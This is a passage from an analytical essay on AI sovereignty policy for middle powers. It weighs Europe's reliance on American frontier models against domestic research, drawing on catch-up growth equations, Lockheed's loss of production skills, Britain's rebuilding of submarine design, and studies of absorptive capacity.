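According to the epilogue, Europe should have created special zones where data-centre permits took three months instead of two years, and invited American companies to build there. Tens of gigawatts of capacity might have raised Europe's share of world compute from 5 per cent to 15 or 20 per cent in five years, enough to make Washington hesitate to cut off access. The former official defends temporarily suspending the rules for one sector to save the European social model everywhere else.

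The project's summary, Europe 2031 (2026), makes its recommendations conditional on the data centres staying under European jurisdiction and the American partners guaranteeing access to frontier models. Governments should also screen foreign investment in European manufacturers and adopt labour laws like Denmark's, which make it easier for firms to dismiss workers but provide income support and retraining. The summary treats human dignity, equality and Europe's freedom to shape its own future as non-negotiable. The project does not call for Europe to own a frontier developer, and considers it unlikely that Europe can still compete in language models.

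The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) attacks this bargain in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, published in November. She says it would have Europe give "pretty much anything" for access, by offering the American cloud giants energy and permitting incentives in return for guaranteed models. She agrees that Europe needs compute, but asks why the Americans should build it, and why Europe's economy should rest on American models when open ones have narrowed the gap.

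Caffarra also argues that the guarantees would fail, because the party with better alternatives takes most of the gains, and a factory reorganised around one company's model and cloud no longer has an alternative. She expects few contracts to survive as circumstances change, and points to the European businesses that relied on promises of fair treatment from American search engines and app stores. In her October essay, *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she concludes that Europe must build its own chain of computing and AI. This is a call for European ownership, but not the strong version, because she does not accept that Europe's future depends on having the very latest model.

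"Pretty much anything" overstates what Juijn and colleagues propose, since they set conditions and want to suspend rules in only one sector. But they name no sum or concession at which Europe should refuse a deal, and principles as general as dignity and equality would rule out few data-centre deals. Kaltheuner (2026) makes the criticism more precise in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*. She argues that Europe could either ignore a real danger or commit itself to acting on one that isn't real, and that the scenario does not address the second mistake.

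Europe's bargaining power depends largely on whether American suppliers are short of chips or customers. In the scenario, American companies lose nothing by turning Europeans away, because others are waiting for the same computing power. *The AI Sell-Off Gives EU Leverage Over Big Tech* (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026) argues that American technology firms now need European customers to recover their investments, pointing to the $8.7 trillion in value that Nasdaq companies lost between 6 October and 20 November. If so, Europe can get access for less than Juijn and colleagues would pay. Six weeks of falling share prices and an assumption that chips will stay scarce until 2031 are both weak grounds for a five-year plan.

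Caffarra's point about alternatives supports the moderate version most, because a country can switch models only if it has people who can test, run and adapt the replacement. In *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, von Thun makes a related complaint that the scenario's coalition of middle powers would use its joint leverage mainly to secure access, when it could build capability among its members.

### What second-tier work teaches

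A team that only adapts finished models gains little of the tacit knowledge needed to train one. People may therefore not learn enough from testing foreign models and fine-tuning open ones to replace them when necessary, though the moderate version assumes they do.

Leicht's budget suggests that engineers learn something from second-tier work, though not enough to lead. He would recruit mainly from frontier laboratories and would not copy the structure of companies such as Mistral and Cohere, which never came close to the frontier. Yet he would spend $25 billion to buy about half of the second-tier sector, and he calls its teams valuable concentrations of talent. Some of that money pays for data and intellectual property, so it is only a rough measure of what the engineers know. He complains that second-tier companies' models are of little strategic use, but a company can produce such models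 and still train good engineers.

Britain shows that a state can evaluate frontier models without a frontier developer of its own. Its AI Security Institute and the American counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Juijn and colleagues, in the part of their story that follows real events, recount that Anthropic invited the institute to test Mythos when no other European government had access. The institute's expertise may have helped to earn that invitation, although Britain is also a close American ally. But Google DeepMind began in London, and British evaluators have probably learned from people who train such models. A country with no such laboratory nearby would have to train its evaluators on national projects or attract them from abroad.

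A government would also have to keep the specialists it trains. Woodward and Rogoyski worry about experts leaving for countries with better machines, but they also cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017. A government that trains specialists today may lose fewer of them than it would have a decade ago.

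Replacing a foreign model is harder than evaluating one, and Britain has yet to show that it can replace one. A group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI and plans to release it in late 2026. The result will show how capable a model a country can build on a machine of that size. Whether the engineers keep the skills they gain will depend on someone paying them to build the next model.

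## Whether a follower keeps its distance, falls behind or loses skills

Economists have studied a version of this question since 1966, when Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps described how a country learns from more advanced ones. In their account, a country takes in some share of the know-how it lacks each year, and takes in more if its people are better educated. Written as a short equation, this account implies that a country that mostly copies will stay a constant distance behind the leader, fall further and further behind, or lose know-how it once had, depending on the inputs. Supporters and critics of relying on foreign AI disagree, in effect, about which of these will happen.

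### The catch-up equation

Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, write the idea as an equation for one year's progress. With simpler symbols, and with a last term added for know-how that the country loses, it is:

change in *A* over the year = *nA* + *m*(*F* − *A*) − *dA*

Here *A* is the follower's capability and *F* is the capability of the frontier. Aghion and Jaravel measure both by productivity, roughly how much an economy produces from given labour and capital. The other symbols are rates:

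- *n* is the follower's own innovation, the fraction by which its research raises its capability in a year without foreign help.
- *m* is the share of the gap to the frontier that it closes in a year by copying and adapting.
- *d* is the fraction of its know-how that it loses in a year, as people retire, emigrate or get out of practice.
- *g* is the yearly growth of the frontier itself.

Dividing by *A* gives the follower's growth rate, *n* + *m*(*F*/*A* − 1) − *d*. The further behind the follower is, the larger *F*/*A* becomes and the faster it grows. Aghion and Jaravel call this the advantage of backwardness, a phrase that goes back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. A follower that grows more slowly than the frontier loses ground, but losing ground speeds it up, until its growth equals *g*. Setting the growth rate equal to *g* and rearranging gives the ratio at which it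 settles:

*A*/*F* = *m* / (*m* + *g* + *d* − *n*)

The formula holds as long as *n* is smaller than *g* + *d*. Otherwise the follower overtakes the frontier on its own research.

A follower that invents nothing (*n* = 0) still grows as fast as the frontier in the long run, staying a fixed distance behind it. This is roughly what supporters of reliance expect. Critics can reply that the copying rate *m* is not fixed, since Aghion and Jaravel treat copying as an investment that also takes research.

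### A worked example

Suppose that frontier AI capability doubles every year (*g* = 1) and that a follower closes half the gap each year (*m* = 0.5). These numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not based on measurements.

| Follower | *m* | *n* | *d* | Share of frontier capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only learns from abroad | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 1.6 years |
| Also does its own research | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 38% | 1.4 years |
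| Learns from abroad but loses know-how | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 28% | 1.85 years |
| Learns half as fast | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 2.3 years |

If the frontier's capability doubles every year and a follower that only learns from abroad closes half the gap each year, the follower stays at a third of the frontier's capability. The gap is then twice the follower's own capability, so closing half of it doubles that capability. The frontier doubles too, so the ratio holds. The follower is about 1.6 years behind, because tripling takes about 1.6 yearly doublings.

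A country's own research, if worth 20 per cent a year, shortens its lag by about eleven weeks. Losing 30 per cent of its know-how every year lengthens the lag by about three months, and learning half as fast lengthens it by almost nine. On these numbers, a country should worry most about whatever determines *m*.

If a cut-off ends all learning from abroad and the country neither innovates nor forgets (*m*, *n* and *d* are all 0), its capability stays constant while the frontier doubles every year. Its ratio to the frontier halves every year, from 33 per cent to 17 and then 8, and the lag grows by a year every year. If the country's own research raised its capability by 20 per cent a year, the lag would grow by about nine months a year. If it did no research and lost 30 per cent of its know-how annually, the lag would grow by eighteen months a year.

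Restoring supply repairs most of the damage quickly. A follower that lost supply for one year and fell to 17 per cent is back at 29 per cent one year after supply resumes and 32 per cent after two. An interruption as short as the nineteen days in June 2026 would barely change its level. But this recovery depends on the country still learning at its old rate, which it may not do if the people who did the learning have found other work.

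### Productivity, AI capability and rented access

Economists designed these equations for national productivity, and AI capability differs mainly in growing much faster. American income per head grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1870 and 2003. If a frontier grows at that rate and a follower closes half of the gap each year, the follower trails by two years and has 96 per cent of the frontier's capability. If the frontier doubles every year, the same follower trails by slightly less than two years but has only a third of the frontier's capability.

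A lag in AI capability does far more harm in cyber defence than in routine work, so a country with a third of the frontier's capability does not necessarily have a third of its income. Calculating the income or security lost to a lag would require a separate estimate for each kind of work, and the equation does not include these estimates.

AI capability also has no natural unit. One could count the frontier as climbing one step a year instead of doubling. A follower that closed half of the gap each year would then end up two years behind, compared with 1.6 in the first calculation. The choice of unit changes the lag in years a little, but the ratio between the two capability levels depends on it completely, so it is safer to describe AI gaps as lags.

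The most important mismatch is with countries that rent their AI. Renting keeps their use of AI level with the frontier but adds little to *A*, which is all the equation describes. Most citizens have no reason to notice the difference while supply lasts.

After a cut-off, the country may be able to run better models than it can build. Epoch AI found a four-month gap between open and closed models. If capability doubles every year, a stored open model therefore starts at about 79 per cent of the frontier, compared with 38 per cent for the follower in the example that does its own research. The stored model's capability relative to the frontier then halves every year, while the follower's falls by only 40 per cent because its researchers keep adding 20 per cent a year. On these numbers, the follower's own models overtake the stored one after about four years. A government that fears a cut-off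 lasting months should therefore store weights first, while one that fears a cut-off lasting many years has a reason to fund research as well, preferably research that starts from the stored model.

### When distance itself slows learning

With the numbers above, the Nelson–Phelps equation implausibly implies that a country starting with no AI know-how would reach a quarter of the frontier's capability within a year, because half of the gap would flow in even if nobody there could learn from it. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares the equation with a version in which being further behind the frontier makes learning harder.

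In the threshold version, the follower's growth from catching up is *m*(1 − *A*/*F*) instead of the Nelson–Phelps *m*(*F*/*A* − 1). The two expressions are almost equal when the follower is close to the frontier, but as it falls back, the Nelson–Phelps expression rises without limit while the threshold expression never exceeds *m*. In the threshold version, the ratio *A*/*F* settles at 1 − (*g* + *d* − *n*)/*m*, which is positive only if *m* + *n* is larger than *g* + *d*. A follower that does no research and forgets nothing therefore needs *m* to be larger than *g*. If *m* is smaller, the follower keeps falling further behind.

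The example's follower, with *m* = 0.5 and *g* = 1, falls short of that threshold. Starting from one third of the frontier, it drops to 22 per cent after one year, 15 per cent after two and 11 per cent after three. Over the same three years, its lag doubles from 1.6 years to 3.2. It would need *m* = 1.5 to stay at one third of the frontier. Under the other equation, the same country would keep pace indefinitely.

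Benhabib and Spiegel suggest that a leader's technology may not suit the circumstances of a follower far behind it, for instance because the leader has much more capital per worker. Similarly, methods for keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for months are of little use to an AI laboratory with one thousand.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on data from 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. They measured education by the average years of schooling of people over 25, and progress by *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Their formula covers both versions, with a parameter that equals 1 in the threshold version and −1 in the Nelson–Phelps version. Their preferred estimate of the parameter was 3.2, with a standard error of 1.9. This estimate is imprecise, but it is more than two standard errors from −1,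 so it favours the threshold version.

They then calculated that a country had needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to grow as fast as America's. Twenty-seven countries had less, and 22 of them grew more slowly than the United States over the next 35 years. The exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Benhabib and Spiegel contrast the 27 countries below the threshold with the whole sample, in which they say 49 of 84 countries grew faster than the United States. But in their own table, only 32 countries grew faster than the United States and 51 grew more slowly. The slower group includes 81 per cent of the countries below the threshold, but also 29 of the 56 followers above it, or 52 per cent. Benhabib and Spiegel rightly describe the comparison as "not a formal test". They derived the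 threshold from the same growth record that they then compared it with, and their other specifications put it anywhere between 1.29 and 2.75 years of schooling.

Later work supports this general pattern. In *International spillovers in a world of technology clubs*, Stöllinger (2013) used a statistical method to search the data for breaks and found two, which divide countries into three groups by education. The middle group gained most from being behind, while the least educated group gained little, although it had the most to learn.

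None of this shows that any middle power is below a threshold for AI. They all passed two years of average schooling long ago, and what matters for AI might be trained researchers, chips or something else that nobody has estimated. But the threshold rises when the leader innovates faster, because in the equation a higher *g* raises the *m* that a follower needs. Benhabib and Spiegel's figure rose from 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to 1.95 in 1995 because Americans had become better educated, which sped up innovation. If AI starts to speed up research in the leading laboratories, a country that was keeping pace could drop below the threshold even if it was doing no worse than before.

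### Know-how that decays

A country can fall behind the frontier without losing any capability it already has. *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (Stokey, 2012) also allows for a country going backwards. In its economic model, technology flows into a country from abroad, and a constant fraction of what the country already has decays every year. The inflow depends on the gap to the frontier, the skills of the workforce relative to the frontier, and a barrier that represents tariffs, capital controls, civil conflict and anything else that keeps ideas out. A country keeps pace only if the inflow covers both the decay and the growth of the frontier.

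If a country's barrier is low, its people are skilled and it does not start too far behind, it eventually grows as fast as the frontier, and its technology level settles at more than half of the frontier's. Otherwise its technology falls to a minimum level and stays there, however far the frontier advances.

Stokey simulates a country that was doing well and then raises its barrier to foreign technology. In one case, technology becomes about three times as hard to bring in. Output growth falls from 1.9 to 1.1 per cent a year and then slowly recovers, but output ends up about 24 per cent below the path it would otherwise have followed. In a second case, the barrier is so high that almost no technology enters. Technology decays by 3 per cent a year and reaches the minimum after 20 years, and output declines throughout. Stokey has in mind governments that close their own economies, but an export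 ban by a supplier would have the same effect in the model because it would also reduce the inflow.

Stokey also compares two policies that lead to the same income in the end. If the country lowers its barrier to foreign technology, its technology gets almost all the way to its new level within five years. If it subsidises education instead, output falls at first, because people spend more time learning, and takes about two decades to regain its old position relative to the frontier. This favours importing if a country already has the skills to use what it imports. But in Stokey's model, imported technology belongs to everyone in the country and decays only slowly, so the result applies poorly to rented AI, which can disappear overnight, and better to downloaded weights.

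The simulations depend on the 3 per cent rate, which Stokey did not measure. She set it equal to the rate at which she assumes people's skills decay, which is close to an estimate from 1976. A rate like that makes almost no difference when the frontier doubles every year. In the worked example, losing 3 per cent of know-how annually adds about ten days to a lag of 1.6 years. Forgetting would have to be roughly ten times as fast to noticeably affect a country's distance from such a frontier.

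### Forgetting at Lockheed

Lockheed is a well-documented case of a company that quickly lost skills. Aircraft builders normally get faster with practice, and engineers long assumed that each doubling of the total number built cuts the cost of a plane by about 20 per cent. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) uses Lockheed's labour records for the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner of which the company built 250 between 1970 and 1984. Labour per plane fell as usual until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first, but then it began to rise.

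Output during those years swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Benkard found that the rise in hours fitted a model in which experience fades. Each month, the company keeps 96 per cent of the previous month's experience, an estimate with a very small margin of error, and adds the planes it has just finished. He tested several other explanations, including a strike in late 1977, changes in the rate of production and the cost of hiring new workers, and none fitted. Counting all past planes equally leaves about 45 per cent of the variation in labour hours unexplained. Allowing for fading, and for a new version of the plane introduced in 1978, cuts this to about 7 per cent.

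A factory that keeps 96 per cent of its experience each month keeps about 61 per cent over a year. Productivity falls by less than experience does. On Benkard's estimates, a factory that built nothing for a year would need over a third more labour for its next plane, so its output per hour would be about 27 per cent lower. That is close to the *d* = 0.3 in the worked example, but it applies to a factory that has stopped work entirely.

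Lockheed could have lost skills without any individual worker forgetting anything. The company laid people off when orders fell and often couldn't get them back when orders returned. Its contract with the machinists' union let senior workers move into better jobs and displace junior workers during layoffs, so a single vacancy could move as many as ten people into work that was new to them.

Benkard also found that about 70 per cent of experience carried over to the new version, the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and fewer doors. The first L-1011-500 took about 25 per cent more labour than another plane of the old type would have. The two shared a factory and most of their design, so 70 per cent is probably near the upper limit for moving between products. Fine-tuning somebody else's AI model and training one from scratch have less in common than the two airliners did, so a government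 that pays for fine-tuning to preserve training skills can expect to keep only part of them.

It is uncertain whether AI teams forget as quickly as Lockheed did. Benkard doubts that forgetting matters in every industry. At the time, researchers had documented it only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, where the work is labour-intensive, individual workers do much of the learning and staff turnover is high. An AI team is small, and much of what it knows is in code that stays readable after its writers leave. Such a team could plausibly forget more slowly, as long as it stays together.

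National AI projects have long gaps between training runs, however, and their staff are in demand elsewhere. A team that forgot at Lockheed's rate and waited two years for its next run would start with less than 40 per cent of the experience it had gained. The loss is faster if the best people leave for a stronger laboratory. Aghion and Jaravel report a study of American states in which spending on research education raised growth most in the most productive states. Skilled workers who moved there from less advanced states accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the effect.

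### Rebuilding British submarine design

A national industry can lose its skills too. Britain designed its Vanguard submarines during the Cold War and did not sign a contract for the next class, the Astute, until March 1997. RAND, an American research institute, concluded in a 2011 study for Britain's Ministry of Defence that the country's ability to design and build submarines had atrophied in between.

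Almost 20 years separated the two design efforts. Employment at the shipyard in Barrow, in north-west England, had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Many designers and engineers had retired or changed careers, and many suppliers of specialised parts had left the business. The yard had kept some staff busy building surface ships, but RAND found this work very different from building nuclear submarines. The yard had not tested the first boat of a new class for nearly 17 years. Soon after the new submarine's launch in 2007, an oil pump failed and the bearings of two turbine generators ran metal on metal.

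By August 2002 Britain's Astute submarine programme was more than three years late. The next year Britain arranged with the American government for about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, to help. About a dozen worked at the yard in Barrow and the rest worked from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, helped to produce the detailed drawings and taught the yard a quicker way to fit out hull sections. One of them later became director of the whole project. By 2009 the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over its original price, and the first boat was 57 months late.

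The long gap caused only part of this. The ministry and its contractor agreed a price below the ministry's own estimate. The ministry handed responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine. Both assumed that new design software would save labour, but it increased the labour needed. Construction began before the drawings were ready. RAND's account gives no way to divide the 53 per cent among these causes.

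Some of the mistakes resulted from lost skill. The ministry had let many of its specialists go, and had cut its staff at the yard from 50 during the Vanguard programme to four. RAND describes this as losing the ability to be an informed customer. This supports the moderate case for research at home, because a ministry that had kept more of its engineers would have been more likely to notice that the price was too low and the design far from finished.

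RAND argues that planners should have compared the cost of avoiding a gap with the cost of starting again after one, and that they left out the second cost. It does not conclude that Britain should have built submarines it didn't need just to keep people in practice. An earlier report for the ministry, *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005), recommended a compromise in which the country keeps a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen through the years when there is little to build. Scott's *UK submarine production faces uphill climb* describes lasting damage, with the industry struggling to deliver the seven Astute boats throughout the quarter century before 2026, partly because it had lost knowledge and skills.

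Britain recovered as much of its submarine expertise as it did because the United States had kept designing submarines and the American government let its engineers help. A country that let its AI engineers go would need the same kind of help to start again. If it had to start again because a foreign government had cut off its access to models, that government would probably also control the laboratories that could teach it.

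## Whether absorbing foreign technology takes domestic research

In the catch-up equation, a follower's distance from the frontier depends mainly on how much of the gap it closes each year by learning from abroad. If a country can learn just as fast without doing research, it loses little by cutting its research budget. If its firms need to do research in order to learn, a country that cuts the budget loses its own inventions and also much of what it would have picked up from other countries. Economists have tested these possibilities on manufacturing, mostly with data from the 1970s and 1980s, and they disagree.

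The strongest figure in favour of relying on access comes from the economists Eaton and Kortum, who estimated that foreign research produced about 85 per cent of productivity growth in France, Germany and Britain in 1988, and about 40 per cent in the United States (cited in Kneller 2002, *Frontier Technology, Absorptive Capacity and Distance*). But France, Germany and Britain also did a great deal of research themselves. Together with Japan and the United States, they held 89 per cent of the accumulated research of the twelve rich countries that Kneller studied. The estimate therefore doesn't show how many foreign ideas France could have used without French laboratories.

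### Why firms need knowledge to gain knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's research both produces new knowledge and teaches its staff enough to recognise, understand and use what outsiders have discovered. They start from the psychological finding that people learn new things by connecting them to what they already know. For example, students who had learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP, another language, much more effectively than beginners did. The earlier knowledge has to come from long practice rather than a brief introduction.

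Firms build absorptive capacity by running factories and sending staff for advanced training, as well as by doing research. A country that uses AI heavily could therefore build some absorptive capacity without any AI laboratories, although its people would mostly learn how to use models.

Many organisations rely on *gatekeepers*, people who follow outside developments and explain them to their colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal warn that this fails if the colleagues lack the background to understand the explanations. It also works badly when technology changes quickly and unpredictably, because nobody knows which department will need a piece of news. It is then better to have many people watching. A national AI institute is a gatekeeper. It can warn a health ministry that a new model makes mistakes with drug doses, but the ministry still needs staff who know what to do about it.

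Firms cannot easily buy the ability to absorb technology at short notice. New technical staff take a long time to become useful, because much of what they need to know concerns the firm's own routines and isn't written down. Hiring, consultants and takeovers work better for firms that already have competent specialists.

Cohen and Levinthal's most worrying idea for a country without AI research is *lockout*. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field gets worse at recognising important advances in it, and so sees no reason to return. Returning also gets more expensive, because the firm has missed the work that later work builds on. They quote the policy scholar Robert Reich on the chemical company Monsanto's decision to stop making one type of silicon: "once off the technological escalator it's difficult to get back on." A government could therefore lock its country out of a field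 through decisions that were each sensible at the time. Cohen and Levinthal deduce lockout from their premises and illustrate it with the makers of electromechanical calculators, some of whom left the industry when electronic calculators arrived, but they do not test it statistically.

### What research budgets reveal

Their statistical test is indirect because nobody can observe how much a firm learns from outsiders. They reasoned that if research helps firms learn, firms should do more of it where outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb. They combined a survey of American research managers with Federal Trade Commission data on 1,719 business units of 318 firms for 1975 to 1977. The managers had rated on a seven-point scale how relevant each of eleven sciences was to progress in their industry, and how much outside sources such as universities and suppliers contributed to that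 progress.

Cohen and Levinthal assumed that firms find basic sciences such as physics harder to use than applied ones such as metallurgy, because basic research is not aimed at their needs. Each extra point of relevance for a basic science was associated with research spending about 0.19 per cent of sales higher, and each extra point for an applied science with spending 0.08 per cent of sales lower. Firms also spent more on research where useful outside knowledge came from universities than where it came from suppliers of materials or equipment.

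Computer science was an exception among the applied sciences, with an effect on spending about as large as that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that a firm needs more research to keep up with a fast-moving field, and this should apply even more strongly to AI today.

Cohen and Levinthal's evidence shows that managers behaved as if research helped their firms learn, but not how much the firms learned. Their theory also implies that a firm's own research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity where the firm can use outside knowledge without any expertise. A clerk who asks a chatbot to translate a letter is close to this case. An engineer who tries to reproduce the chatbot from a technical report is at the other extreme. That work is complex, changes quickly, builds on earlier work and depends on tacit knowledge, and Cohen and Levinthal expect all of these features to make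 a firm's own research more important.

### Whether research speeds up catching up

During the Second World War, Britain gave the Americans its plans for the jet engine, and redrawing them to suit American practice took ten months. Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2000), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, use this example to show that even skilled engineers with full drawings need time and effort to absorb a foreign design. They then test whether research speeds up absorption, using data on 13 manufacturing industries in 12 rich countries from 1970 to 1992.

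For each industry and year, they treated the most productive country as the frontier, and this was most often the United States. In simplified form, their equation for a follower is:

productivity growth = (*a* + *bR*) × gap + *cR* + other influences

- *R* is the industry's research spending as a share of its output.
- The gap is the natural logarithm of the frontier's productivity divided by the follower's, which is 0.69 for a follower half as productive as the frontier.
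- *c* is the effect of research through the industry's own inventions.
- *a* is the share of the gap that the industry closes in a year without any research.
- *b* is the extra share that it closes for each unit of research.

The important part is the interaction term, *bR* × gap. If research only produced inventions, *b* would be zero and research would be worth the same to leaders and followers. If research also helps firms learn, *b* is positive and research is worth most to the industries furthest behind.

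Griffith and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.07, *b* at 1.02 and *c* at 0.42, with *b* about three standard errors from zero. These estimates imply that an industry doing no research would close about 7 per cent of the gap a year, and one spending 5 per cent of its output on research would close about 12 per cent.

The benefit of domestic research depends heavily on how far behind a country is. Finnish manufacturing was about half as productive as the frontier. Griffith and colleagues calculate that if it spent an extra 1 per cent of its output on research, its productivity would grow faster by 0.95 percentage points a year, with 0.41 points coming from Finland's own inventions and 0.54 from learning faster from others. In the United States, which had almost nobody to learn from, the same spending would add only 0.42 points.

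Education also mattered. Once Griffith and colleagues allowed for the share of people with higher education, *a* fell to 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that a country with neither research nor graduates would barely catch up at all, although none of the twelve was in that position. They also calculated how much research and education had each contributed to the followers' long-run gains on the frontier between 1975–82 and 1983–90. Education contributed more in ten of the eleven followers, from 57 per cent of the total in Germany and Sweden to 83 per cent in Canada. The exception was the Netherlands, where research contributed about three-quarters. (The paper's percentages for the Netherlands are the other way round, but they contradict its growth figures and look like a slip.)

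In these data, the closest measure of access to foreign technology is imports from the frontier country. Imports helped industries catch up, especially those far behind the frontier, but this effect was only weakly significant once the equation included research and education. Imports had no detectable effect on innovation.

These estimates could overstate the effect of research on growth. Firms that expect rapid growth may spend more on research beforehand, and the estimated effect would then include growth that would have happened anyway. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but after controlling for permanent differences between each country's industries, they found no sign of it in their equation's errors. Their result is reasonable evidence that research helps, though it does not come from an experiment in which some countries cut research and others did not.

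### Why other estimates favour education

Kneller and Stevens (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity and Frontier Technology*, studied the same twelve countries over almost the same years and reached a different conclusion. They estimated the frontier from all the countries' data rather than assuming that one country defines it, and divided each country's shortfall from the frontier into chance and inefficiency. They then asked whether education and research explained the inefficiency.

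Education explained far more of the differences in efficiency than research spending did. The estimated effect of a 1 per cent increase in years of schooling was 1.17, and that of a 1 per cent increase in research spending was 0.035. But a government can raise a research budget by 1 per cent much more easily than it can lengthen everybody's schooling by 1 per cent. By these estimates, doubling an industry's research spending would raise its efficiency about as much as giving the country's people 2 per cent more schooling, or about a fifth of a year for a population with ten years of schooling. When Kneller and Stevens used a more flexible formula for how labour and capital combine, the effect of research was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of education was still strong.

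Kneller and Stevens think earlier researchers overstated how much domestic research helps a country absorb foreign technology, because those researchers measured the frontier by a single country. If German chemical firms trail American ones and then invent a better process themselves, the gap narrows, and the one-country method can record the German invention as learning from America. Kneller and Stevens instead counted research by the five largest countries as part of the frontier, and found that a 1 per cent increase in that research raised output by about 0.13 per cent. On their account, research matters mainly because it creates technology that every country can use, which would support a small country's choice to leave most research to others.

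The result for education depends on the data. With another widely used set of schooling figures, more education no longer reduced inefficiency, but research still did. The paper gives reasons to think these figures are of poorer quality. Even so, education explains most of the reduction in inefficiency in one dataset and none in the other, so the result is not a safe reason for a country to close its laboratories.

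Kneller's earlier paper found mixed evidence. Across all twelve countries, research raised productivity directly but did not detectably increase the benefit of frontier technology. When he left out the five countries that did most of the research, it did increase the benefit in the other seven (Canada, Denmark, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden). When he studied how quickly countries closed the gap, as Griffith and colleagues had, research sped this up across the whole sample.

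Kneller suggests that large and small countries differ because the smaller ones probably spend less of their research on inventing things and more on understanding what others have invented. In frontier AI, almost every country except the United States and China is in the position of the seven smaller countries. His results therefore give middle powers more reason to do research than the average for all twelve countries suggests, although seven countries are a small sample.

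### Bought technology and in-house research in China

Studies of individual firms can test more directly whether a buyer of foreign technology still needs to do its own research. Bought technology and a firm's own research may be *complements*, meaning each is worth more when the firm has the other, or *substitutes*, meaning a firm that buys technology has less use for research.

Among China's large and medium-sized enterprises, firms that did their own research got more productivity out of the technology they bought, whether the seller was foreign or Chinese. Foreign investment did not make it easier for firms to absorb technology they had bought from abroad.

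In *Complementarity between in-house R&D and technology purchasing*, Hou and Mohnen (2011) found that, among small and medium-sized Chinese manufacturers, bought technology and in-house research reinforced each other in developing new products, but not in developing new production processes or raising output per worker. In-house researchers therefore seem to add most to a purchase when a small firm wants to use it to develop new products.

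In *Determinants of industrial innovation in China*, Sun and Du found from the 2004 economic census that in-house research had become the most important source of innovation in Chinese industry, ahead of bought technology and learning from foreign investors.

Research on Indian manufacturers in the 1990s, by contrast, suggested that imported technology earned a much higher return than in-house research and partly replaced it. One possible reason is that a firm far behind the frontier can gain a lot from a standard foreign design that needs little adaptation. Such a firm may be right to buy technology rather than do its own research, at least until it has used up the easy gains.

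China required foreign carmakers that wanted to build cars there to form joint ventures with Chinese companies. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the Chinese companies learned from their foreign partners. A Chinese company might make better cars than its rivals for many reasons, so the paper compares different aspects of quality within the same car model. For example, if the foreign partner was particularly good at engines but ordinary at interiors, the paper checks whether the cars that the Chinese company sold under its own name had the same strengths.

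Chinese carmakers in joint ventures with foreign companies tended to make their own cars strong in the same areas as their partners' cars, which is good evidence that the foreign companies passed on knowledge. Workers who changed employers and suppliers that served both companies seem to have carried much of it. The ownership link accounted for only 8.3 per cent of the improvement in these Chinese carmakers' own cars between 2001 and 2014, but the rest did not necessarily come from their own research. Workers and suppliers also spread foreign methods to Chinese carmakers without a foreign partner, and the 8.3 per cent covers only the additional benefit of having one.

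The joint ventures may also have weakened the Chinese partners' efforts to design their own cars. The Chinese carmakers that competed best abroad were newer firms with no foreign partner and no ties to the central government, rather than the traditional state-owned companies that had foreign partners. A company that earns a secure income from building its partner's cars has less reason to take risks on its own designs. Critics of reliance on foreign AI fear that good foreign models may discourage domestic ones in the same way. But the newer carmakers also avoided the other burdens of state ownership, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of having a foreign partner.

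Across industries, the gains from joint ventures look larger. *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, by Jiang and colleagues, finds that joint ventures raised productivity and technology both in the Chinese partners and in other Chinese firms, even after allowing for foreign investors' choice of larger, more productive and more innovative partners. The benefit to other firms in the same industry was perhaps twice as large as that from wholly foreign-owned companies. Firms that did a lot of research gained the most, so domestic research increased the benefit even where contact with foreign firms was close and long-lasting.

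The firms that gave up this knowledge often profited from the deals, but their countries may not have benefited. Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimate that American joint ventures in China helped large American firms but hurt smaller ones and lowered workers' real wages. They also estimate that the United States would have been 1.2 per cent better off if it had banned such ventures from 1999. A supplier's government may therefore have the most reason to block access when that access would teach the recipient the most.

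### Which results apply to AI

Most of this evidence concerns the equivalent of using AI well. Only some concerns the ability to make something new, and none concerns advancing the frontier.

| Study | What it measures | Closest AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues; Kneller; Kneller and Stevens | Output from given labour and capital | Mostly use |
| Hou and Mohnen | Output per worker and new processes; new products | Use; adaptation |
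| Sun and Du | Patents and sales of new products | Adaptation and some production |
| Bai and colleagues | Quality of cars sold under Chinese brands | Production |
| Cohen and Levinthal | Firms' research spending | None directly |

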